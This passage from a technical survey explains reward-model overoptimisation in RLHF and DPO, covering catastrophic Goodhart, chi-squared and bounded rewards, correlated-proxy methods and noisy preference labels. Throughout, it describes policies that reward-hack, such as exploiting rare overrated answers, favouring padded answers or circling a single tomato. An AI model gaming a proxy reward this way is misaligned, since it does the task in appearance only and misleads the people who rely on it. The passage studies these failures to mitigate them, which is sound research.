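| Policy | 500 human labels win (%) | Probe labels win (%) | Neither wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 30.4 | 27.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.4 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
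| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.2 | 41.2 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6 | 38.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 28.6 | 47.0 | 24.4 |

Spreading the labels helped clearly in two cases and made little difference in the others. When the competing policy was given more human labels and the probe's budget stayed at 500, the policies trained on probe labels fell behind somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. With DPO, they won or tied only 33 to 39 per cent of the time against policies trained on 50,000 human labels. So for DPO on this dataset, 500 labels and a probe worked about as well as perhaps two to five times as many labels used directly.

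Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates the probe's mistakes best. On the dialogue data, IPO with probe labels sometimes beat training on all 50,000 human labels, and a small human evaluation with four annotators supported this result. Results on the other datasets weaken the claim. On Nectar, IPO policies trained on probe labels won or tied against policies trained on random labels in only 14 to 50 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. If random labels work better than labels that are 75 per cent accurate, the comparison probably measures something besides label quality.

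A probe also misses some preferences because the model's activations don't distinguish them. In PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, activations for preferred and rejected answers were distinct in the original pretrained model. The difference was much smaller or absent in the version trained on mainstream preferences. The pretrained version is therefore better for detecting unusual preferences.

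This method doesn't measure the probe's errors, but a developer could correct for them by using the probe as the judge in debiased DPO. The developer would need to set aside some human labels that weren't used to train the probe. The probe agrees with people more often on its 500 training pairs than on new ones, so a correction estimated from the training pairs would be too small.

### Labelling again as the policy changes

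Any correction measured on old answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Iterated training therefore collects new labels on the latest policy's answers, retrains the reward model and optimises the policy again.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi used simulated labellers to study overoptimisation over repeated rounds of RLHF. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains diminished. Starting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had overoptimised early.

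Performance can also rise and fall as labels accumulate, as it did in the tomato task for the method that learned its reward from preferences alone. By 1,800 labels, the data included many pairs in which the preferred run visited more tomatoes, so the method learned to reward every step onto a tomato square. The resulting policy circled around a single tomato. Results with the repaired reward were steadier on this task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised the repaired reward for longer than usual, the traffic and lockdown policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse.

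### When a proxy can save human labels

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu et al., 2025) gives conditions that are together sufficient for proxy data to reduce the number of expert labels needed. It treats the proxy and the expert as policies that answer prompts. Two prompts must get the same answers from the proxy exactly when they get the same answers from the expert. The expert's way of answering any prompt must be one that the proxy uses for some prompt, though not necessarily the same one. The mapping from the proxy's answers to the expert's must also be smooth, so that similar proxy answers correspond to similar expert answers.

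A proxy might give the wrong dose for every drug but always give the same dose for drugs that an expert would dose alike. The abundant proxy data then shows which prompts belong together, and the expert labels only have to establish the right answer for each group. If the proxy instead gives one answer for adults and children where the expert gives two, no correction based on its answers can separate them, so the developer needs expert labels for each case, as if there were no proxy.

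It is hard to check whether a real judge meets these conditions, because doing so takes the expert labels that the proxy was meant to save. The conditions also show that a proxy can be useful without being accurate, because consistent errors can be easy to correct, and that a usually accurate proxy may still miss the distinctions that matter.

Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that limits how many human labels an unbiased correction can save. If an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many AI labels are available. In the formula for S, halving the labels requires a squared correlation of 0.5 between the judge's labels and people's. The judge in the long-answer example has a squared correlation of 0.34, so the best unbiased correction needs 66 human labels instead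 of 100.

The limit matters most for the strongest models, because few judges are better than they are. The proof covers measuring a model's quality, so it may not apply exactly to training, which uses the labels to compute gradients. ABC-Align avoids the limit by accepting bias. This works well when the judge's bias is small, but the human labels are the only evidence of its size, and a developer with very few of them cannot tell a small bias from a large one.

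## Reward errors that the KL penalty does not stop

A few hundred human labels can reveal a judge's common mistakes, but they will almost certainly miss a mistake that affects one answer in a million. If the judge enormously overrates that answer, a policy can greatly raise its average reward by giving the answer very occasionally, which adds almost nothing to the KL penalty.

### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

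*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and studies what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly, as t grows, than e^(−st) for every s > 0. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit exceeds the target.

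Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t^(−2). The reference model then gives an answer with an error above 10,000 once in 100 million times. Take a policy that copies the reference model except that it gives such answers with probability 10/t, or once in 1,000 times. Each of them has an error of at least 10,000, so the average error rises by about 10 or more. Moving a probability p to answers that had probability q costs

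KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

which is about 0.01 nats here. The table repeats the calculation for other values of t, and for an error whose tail shrinks exponentially.

| t | Probability moved | KL if the tail is t^(−2) | KL if the tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

The KL penalty stays near 10 with the exponential tail because the log-ratio grows in proportion to t, which offsets the shrinking probability. With the heavier tail, the log-ratio grows only as log t, too slowly to offset the shrinking probability, so the penalty approaches zero.

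A larger β does not help. Even at β = 100, the policy at t = 10,000 has a penalty of about 1 and a reward gain of at least 10. The earlier formula for the best policy, π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)/Z, also fails, because Z is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed. No best policy exists, because for any policy, another has a higher penalised reward.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity (one that is not heavy-tailed) can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. If the true reward is light-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the answers are on average no better than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It would be hard to spot by reading samples, because in the example 999 answers in 1,000 still come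 from the reference model's usual distribution.

The same problem can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a simpler kind of optimisation that draws answers from the reference model and keeps those with a proxy reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward of the kept answers back to the reference model's. This happens because a very high proxy reward is then almost always due to an extreme error.

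### Light tails and independent errors

If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward provably grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1 under the reference model. The exponential tilt raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 4, of which 2 comes from the true reward, and the KL divergence is 4 nats. Halving β doubles both gains. A best policy exists at every β only if the tails are thin enough. The exponential error above does not meet this condition, because Z is infinite when β is 1 or less.

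Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. The earlier example with a dull, a good and a padded answer shows why this matters. Its rewards lie between −0.5 and 3, so they have no tails, but a low β still reduces the true reward because the only answer with an error is also the only bad one. Heavy tails are therefore not needed to explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

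### Testing the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The chat model's texts are closer than random tokens to what a policy would write, so the overall evidence favours light tails.

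Because random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one had a log-probability of only about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in reward, whereas the theorem describes gains that need very little divergence.

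These tests measured the reward rather than its error, though a light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed error. They also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can follow a heavy-tailed distribution far enough to cause the same problem.

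Training might not find these policies. A policy that starts from the reference model and trains on two million samples, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, would probably never produce an answer that occurs once in 100 million samples, unless smaller errors led it there step by step. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the reward and the KL divergence may instead grow together. They are more worried about adjusting β to reach a target KL. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy held to a fixed KL can raise it more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

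Current reward models may be safe from this failure, but future rewards might not be. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent trained on profit would be directly optimising a heavy-tailed quantity.

### Penalising the probability ratio

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), so making an answer 1,000 times more likely counts as only 6.9. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

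χ² = Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]²

This equals the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own answers, minus 1. It also limits how much reward a policy can gain from errors. The change in average error is

Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1] [error(y) − average error]

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

√(χ² × variance of the error under the reference model)

If the variance of the errors is 1 and χ² is 0.25, the errors can add at most 0.5 to the average reward. This limit holds even if the errors are not independent of the true reward.

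In the heavy-tailed example, moving a probability of 10/t to answers that had a probability of t^(−2) gives a χ² of about (10/t)² × t², which is 100 at every t. Targeting larger errors therefore no longer lowers the χ² needed for the same gain. But this tail is just heavy enough to have infinite variance, so the bound sets no limit on the gain. A policy can lower χ² by spreading its extra probability over errors of many sizes. With errors up to a million, it can gain 10 at a χ² of about 4. This χ² keeps falling as the largest error grows, but only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of that error.

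A slightly thinner tail of t^(−3) is still heavy, and at t = 10,000 the same move adds only 0.02 nats of KL. But the variance of the error is now 0.75, so any policy that gains 10 from errors must have a χ² of at least 133. With a tail heavier than t^(−2), even a chi-squared penalty fails. Capping the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) would still work in that case, as long as the average error is finite.

The best policy also changes. With an objective of E[r] − (β/2)χ², it is

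π(y) = π_ref(y) [1 + (r(y) − average r)/β]

where the average is over the reference model's answers. The formula holds until some probability would become negative; the policy then sets that probability to zero. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. For the three answers, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1 and −0.5, the results are:

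| Policy | Dull | Good | Padded | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| KL, β = 3.7 (its best) | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.238 |
| χ², β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.268 |
| χ², β = 0.4 (its best) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.75 | 0.438 |
| χ², β = 0.2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 2.17 | 0.125 |

As long as every answer has a probability above zero, the change in true reward equals the covariance between proxy and true reward under the reference model, divided by β. That covariance is 0.085 here, so lowering β raises the true reward until the dull answer's probability reaches zero at β = 0.4. Below that, the policy can move probability only from the good answer to the padded one, and overoptimisation returns. If the padded answer had been common enough to make the covariance negative, any amount of optimisation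 would have lowered the true reward.

### A chi-squared version of DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add this penalty to DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their theory suggests that existing methods overoptimise on a fixed dataset because they waste information in the labels, not because the labels contain too little information to avoid it.

DPO depends on solving the formula for the best policy to find the reward. That fails with a pure chi-squared penalty because some answers can have a probability of exactly zero, like the dull one above. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together, using half of χ² plus the KL divergence. With z for π(y)/π_ref(y), the reward is then βφ(z) plus a constant, where φ(z) = z + log z, and the DPO loss becomes

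loss = −log σ(β[φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)])

DPO uses log z where χPO uses φ(z). χPO also clips the expression inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

Suppose the preferred answer has become 100 times more likely than under the reference model, while the rejected answer's probability has not changed. Under DPO the gap is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the strength of the next update, σ(−0.46), is still 0.39. Under χPO the gap is 103.6 and the strength is 0.00003, so the pair has almost no further effect on the policy. If instead the preferred answer's probability is unchanged and the rejected answer has become 100 times less likely, the gap is 4.6 under DPO and 5.6 under χPO. χPO therefore strongly limits how much more likely a preferred answer can become, but hardly changes how far the probability of a rejected answer can fall.

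The theoretical benefit concerns coverage. For any comparison policy, define

C = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over that policy's answers = 1 + χ²

A policy that always gives the good answer has C = 1/0.25 = 4, and one that always gives the padded answer has C = 20. With a suitable β, χPO's true reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ. Here n is the number of labelled pairs, |Π| the number of policies that the model can represent, and V a limit on the implicit reward gaps. Matching the first of those policies to a given accuracy therefore needs a fifth as many labels as matching the second. For DPO, the corresponding requirement depends on the largest C of any policy that the model can represent. If one such policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a billion times, that C is a billion.

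Huang and colleagues show that adding the likelihood term from the earlier section to DPO does not guarantee the same protection without a convexity condition, which real language models do not satisfy.

This guarantee also has gaps. Its factor of e^(2R) is about 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to R = 5. The best β depends on C and the true reward, and no one knows how to choose it from data. Choosing β without knowing C and the true reward gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C. The theorem also requires a limit on the implicit reward gap between every pair of answers, labelled or not, but clipping the loss acts only on labelled pairs.

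### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive the chi-squared penalty from a different assumption. Designers choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour, so the proxy and true rewards should have a positive correlation, c, on the reference policy's behaviour. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

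From the correlation alone they prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/c) [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) χ²)]

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. Whenever the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the reference. Maximising it is the same as maximising

E[r] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − c²)

In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.25 and λ is 0.71. The resulting policy gives the good answer 61 per cent of the time and the padded answer the rest. The bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.11, and the actual gain is 0.20. But the developer has to know the correlation, c, to set λ correctly. A developer who assumed a correlation of 0.8 would set λ to 0.44, and the policy would give the padded answer 93 per cent of the time, with a true reward of −0.40.

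For a policy that takes many actions, Laidlaw and colleagues measure χ² on occupancy, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Small changes in each action can add up. In their insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Measuring χ² on occupancy is equivalent to measuring it on actions for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but the two would differ for a language model that uses tools over many turns.

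The table shows the median true reward over five runs for each type of penalty at its best strength (higher is better). The language model was trained against a small reward model, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
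| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Most of the improvement comes from measuring occupancy. When the penalty applied to actions, χ² beat KL on only two of the five tasks. For the language model, χ² led by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation between the KL runs (0.27), although the χ² runs varied much less (0.07). χ² also worked well over a wider range of penalty strengths. This matters because the researchers used the true reward to select the best strength for the table, which a developer couldn't do.

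### Preparing for the worst true reward

The bound above is not as tight as it could be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation c with the proxy and look for the policy whose worst result across all of them is best. They solve the adversary's side exactly. Let a be the policy's average proxy reward after rescaling the proxy to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's behaviour. The objective becomes

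c × a − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − a²)

One part of the policy's movement away from the reference follows the proxy, and the correlation determines that part's effect on the true reward. The adversary controls only the effect of the rest, whose size is χ² − a², but Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty applies to all of χ². In the three-answer example, the new objective selects the policy with a true reward of 0.438, and that policy's guaranteed gain of 0.21 equals its actual gain.

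Rearranging the two bounds shows that they are positive for exactly the same policies. The robust version therefore certifies no additional policy as better than the reference. However, it gives a more accurate worst case for each policy, so using it to select a policy may give a better result.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five tasks. It had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of the difference came from the implementation. Both methods use a small classifier to estimate the probability ratio, but the original code trained it too little, so policies drifted into situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the classifier for longer also improved the earlier method.

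Choosing c still required trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case reward. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and was 0.4 for the language model. Because c also defines the set of rewards over which the worst case is taken, a good worst-case reward doesn't show that the chosen c is right. A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking, and lets the adversary choose the weights. The weights then indicate which features a policy might be exploiting. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from the sum.

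Planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* minimises the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the policy's true reward and that of the best policy under the same true reward. If the proxy's errors on one prompt can add up to at most δ, the adversary does most damage by raising the reward of a single answer by δ, and the worst-case regret is

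max over answers y of [r(y) + δ(1 − π(y))] − E[r]

The best policy keeps most of the probability on the top-scoring answer and moves more of it to the closest rivals as δ grows. With the three answers and δ = 4, the policy gives the padded answer 75 per cent of the time and the good one 25 per cent. At δ = 10 the shares are 50 and 30 per cent, and with a very large δ all three answers become equally likely. The true reward never rises above 0.17, below the reference model's 0.225. The exact solution ignores the reference model's probabilities, so it cannot take into account that the padded answer was rare. The theoretical argument for using regret rather than worst-case reward applies when the proxy ranks answers correctly but gets the distances between their rewards wrong, and here the ranking itself is wrong.

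During training, the method adds a bonus to the proxy reward for high-scoring answers that the policy seldom gives. It also increases δ as the KL divergence grows, using the divergence to gauge how unreliable the reward has become rather than penalising it. With this method, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, averaged over five runs, compared with 1.20 for proximal policy optimisation and 1.27 for GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Planning for the worst-case reward was too cautious and reached only 0.79.

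None of these runs included a KL penalty, so the results do not show that the regret method works better than a KL penalty. A simpler version of the bonus peaked at 1.17, below GRPO. The researchers also used a stronger reward model to set δ and tune other settings, which gave the regret method some information about the true reward. Like the other methods, the regret method can still get worse after its peak.

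### Bounding the reward

A more direct remedy is to limit the reward any answer can receive. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.01 nats, a policy can gain at most about 0.07, however large the errors were before the limit. The limit has to apply to each answer's score, because limiting only the average reward leaves the incentive to produce extreme answers unchanged and can drive the KL divergence to zero, as Kwa and colleagues point out.

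Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a simple version called Preference As Reward (PAR):

shaped reward = σ(r(y) − r(y_ref))

where y_ref is an answer from the reference model to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. An answer that scores the same earns 0.50, one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 6 points higher earns 0.998. An error of 10,000 then adds at most 0.002 to the reward of that last answer.

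The shaped reward also rises fastest near zero, where training starts. Fu and colleagues want this because they found low rewards safer to optimise than high ones. In their experiments, several methods began to fail when the proxy reward passed about 6. The reward model's predicted preference matched an AI judge's choices well up to about 0.8 but was unreliable above that.

The model was a Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback with proximal policy optimisation. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the model before this training, judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

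| Method | After one pass through the data (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped reward | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Averaged weights of several reward models | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 |

PAR gave the developer far more time to stop training, though its best policy was no better. In a second pass through the data, PAR's win rate stayed high while those of the rescaled reward and the averaged reward models fell. Clipping failed, probably because its limits follow the running mean of the rewards, which rises as the policy finds higher scores. PAR compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and one per prompt was enough. Using σ(r) with no reference answer worked much worse.

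Extreme errors may not be the main reason for these collapses. Proximal policy optimisation trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a partly written answer will eventually receive. Fu and colleagues found that large rewards made the critic's training unstable and that bounded rewards stabilised it. In their setting, GRPO, which has no critic, showed no reward hacking even with unbounded rewards, and PAR improved its later results only slightly. Much of PAR's benefit may therefore be specific to algorithms with a critic.

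Bounding also leaves the order of the scores unchanged. In the three-answer example, with the dull answer as the reference, the shaped rewards are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95. With a KL penalty, the highest attainable true reward is 0.29, compared with 0.238 for the original scores, because bounding shrinks the padded answer's lead. But the padded answer still ranks first, as would an answer that the reward model overrates because of mislabelled pairs.

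### When large differences are real

Bounding a reward limits all very high scores as if they were errors, but some reflect real differences in quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose true reward is profit, which is heavy-tailed. If the agent is trained on clipped profits, it has no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

The same loss of information affects rare, serious failures. Suppose one policy for answering medical questions always scores 2 points above the reference answer. Another scores 4 points above it 90 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent of the time it gives dangerous advice and correctly scores 100 points below. The average scores are 2 and −6.4. After shaping, the averages are 0.881 and 0.884, because once an answer is certain to lose the comparison, making it more harmful does not lower its shaped score any further.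 Training therefore slightly favours the dangerous policy.

Stretching the curve to σ(gap/50) restores the right order, with an average shaped reward of 0.51 for the safe policy and 0.48 for the other. But an answer that the reward model overrates by 100 points now gets 0.88, while a good answer that is 4 points better than the reference gets only 0.52.

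## When labels are wrong

A label flip records the worse answer in a preference pair as the better one, so training moves the policy towards the worse answer. Bounding the reward doesn't help, because the answers are still ranked in the wrong order. The methods in this section assume that one answer in each pair is better, so pairs on which groups of raters truly disagree need other methods.

### How many labels are wrong

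*RE-PO* (2026) notes that large datasets contain errors because annotators differ in expertise, receive inconsistent instructions, and sometimes make little effort or answer dishonestly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpful and harmless dialogues.

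Agreement between raters provides a rough check on the error rate. If each rater independently picks the worse answer with probability ε, two raters agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Galatolo and Beloucif put agreement on such dialogues at about 63 per cent, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.25. This calculation counts every disagreement as an error, so it overstates the rate if some raters have different preferences, but it understates the rate if raters tend to make the same mistakes.

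Labelling errors are concentrated in close calls. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 128 pairs from the same dataset by how clearly a small language model separated the two answers. A reward model agreed with the labels on 83 per cent of the clearly separated half and 59 per cent of the other half. Close calls are also common. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400.

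Researchers mainly simulate errors with random flips, which reverse each label with the same probability ε, or pair-dependent flips, whose probability varies between pairs. In Im and Li's version of pair-dependent flips, the probability is σ(−gap/ω), where the gap is the difference in true reward and ω sets the level of uncertainty. At ω = 2, raters choose the worse answer 44 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.5, and 18 per cent of the time when it is 3. Xu and colleagues let the probability depend on answer length and other features, since long answers are harder to compare.

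### From weaker preferences to memorised errors

Suppose a share p of all raters prefer y_w, and random errors then reverse each label with probability ε. The share of recorded labels that favour y_w is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that randomly flipping labels at rate ε moves the DPO optimum from βh = log(p/(1 − p)) to log(q/(1 − q)), where q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.77, so the better answer still wins most comparisons, but the best βh falls from 2.94 to 1.21. Im and Li's pair-dependent flips also preserve the order of the answers. On average, they divide every gap by ω, which has the same effect as multiplying β by ω.

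Some labelling errors that depend on the pair reverse the order of the two answers. If raters usually pick the longer answer, whatever its quality, most labels can be wrong on pairs where the shorter answer is better. Collecting more labels of the same kind only reinforces the mistake, as it does with a systematically biased AI judge.

When each pair has only one label, no other label on that pair can offset a mistake. The policy has to learn from similar pairs instead, which it can do at first. Suppose a fifth of the labels are flipped and the policy has learned to rank every pair correctly, with a gap of 2 in βh. Each correct label now has a gradient weight of σ(−2) = 0.12, and each flipped label has a weight of 0.88. The flipped labels therefore supply 65 per cent of the total weight, up from 20 per cent at the start of training. The correct and flipped labels balance when the gap is log(0.8/0.2)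 = 1.39. Beyond that, the policy can lower the loss only by treating the flipped pairs differently from the rest, which means memorising them.

### Smoothing and debiasing

The simplest repair is conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note. It treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

On a single pair, this loss is lowest at βh = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 at ε = 0.1, 1.39 at ε = 0.2 and 0.41 at ε = 0.4. Like IPO's bounded target, this finite minimum stops one label from widening the gap without limit. The technique is also called label smoothing.

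Smoothing limits the gap but doesn't undo the bias. Random flips have already moved the recorded share towards 50 per cent, and smoothing moves it further. In the example with p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, flips reduce the best βh from 2.94 to 1.21, and smoothing reduces it again to 0.67.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the bias instead. Their robust DPO subtracts some of the loss for the reversed label:

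loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss for the label) − ε × (loss for its reverse)] / (1 − 2ε)

The robust loss is a weighted sum of the plain losses for the recorded label and its reverse. The weights are 1.33 and −0.33 at ε = 0.2, and 3 and −2 at ε = 0.4. On average, the sum equals the plain loss on clean labels. For example, if the policy ranks a pair correctly with a margin βh of 1, the plain loss is 0.31 for the correct label and 1.31 for its reverse. At ε = 0.2, the robust loss is −0.02 if the recorded label is correct and 1.65 if it is flipped. Since 80 per cent of recorded labels are correct, the average is 0.31.

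For any single record, however, the robust loss has no minimum. As the gap h widens, the loss for the label approaches zero, while the loss for the reversed label grows in proportion to βh. The reversed-label loss has a negative weight, so the total falls without limit. At ε = 0.2, the total is −3.3 when βh is 10 and −33 when βh is 100. Under plain DPO, the gradient with respect to βh shrinks towards zero as the gap widens, but under the robust loss its magnitude never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2.

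The table shows where each loss settles at ε = 0.2. The first three rows assume many recorded labels for the same pair.

| Raters who truly prefer y_w | Plain DPO, clean labels | Plain DPO, flipped labels | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 2.94 |
| One recorded label | no finite value | no finite value | 1.39 | no finite value |

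Robust DPO therefore needs something else to limit the gap. The proof that it works does this by bounding the size of the policy's parameters. In practice, the limit has to come from early stopping or from the similarity between pairs.

Chowdhury and colleagues point out another drawback of the robust loss. It pushes harder than plain DPO towards the recorded answer on every pair, including the flipped ones. The updates are right on average because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones, but they are noisier. For log-linear policies, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 2.8 at 20, 6.3 at 30 and 25 at 40.

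The theory assumes that ε is known, but developers tune it on held-out data. Overestimating ε is riskier than underestimating it. The robust loss in effect replaces the recorded share q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When the recorded share is 0.77 and the true flip rate is 0.2, an assumed rate of 0.1 gives a βh of 1.64, which is too small but finite. An assumed rate of 0.3 gives a share of 1.18, which is above 1, so the loss has no minimum even with unlimited labels.

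### How the two repairs perform

Most tests flip some of the labels in an existing dataset and treat the original labels as correct. Experimenters then know how many labels they flipped, but not how many are wrong in total. If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 20 per cent of all labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 35 per cent.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They used only pairs with clearly different scores, so the labels were unusually clean before they flipped 40 per cent of them. With the flipped labels, plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88. Conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, reached 0.83, and robust DPO, which debiases the loss, reached 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. When they applied the same corrections to a reward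 model and then used reinforcement learning, smoothing raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.87 and debiasing raised it to 0.94.

Later comparisons are less favourable to robust DPO. The table gives win rates from two papers that used both methods as baselines. Zhu and colleagues flipped labels at random, while Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on the pair. The rates are comparable only within a row.

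| Model, dataset and share of flips | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AlpacaFarm, 30% random | 56.8 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, AlpacaFarm, 30% random | 46.3 | 46.9 | 50.4 |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden, 40% pair-dependent | 26.9 | 49.1 | 54.1 |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback, 40% pair-dependent | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback, 40% pair-dependent | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
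| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback, 40% pair-dependent | 35.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 |

Robust DPO did better than label smoothing when labels were flipped at random, which is the kind of error it was designed for. When the chance of a flip depended on the pair, neither method made much difference to the two larger models. The gains on HH_Golden may be large because the preferred and rejected answers in that dataset are unusually far apart. Plain DPO trained on the original labels ranked 99 per cent of its held-out pairs correctly, so a flipped label there trains the model to prefer a clearly worse answer.

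### When training stops helping

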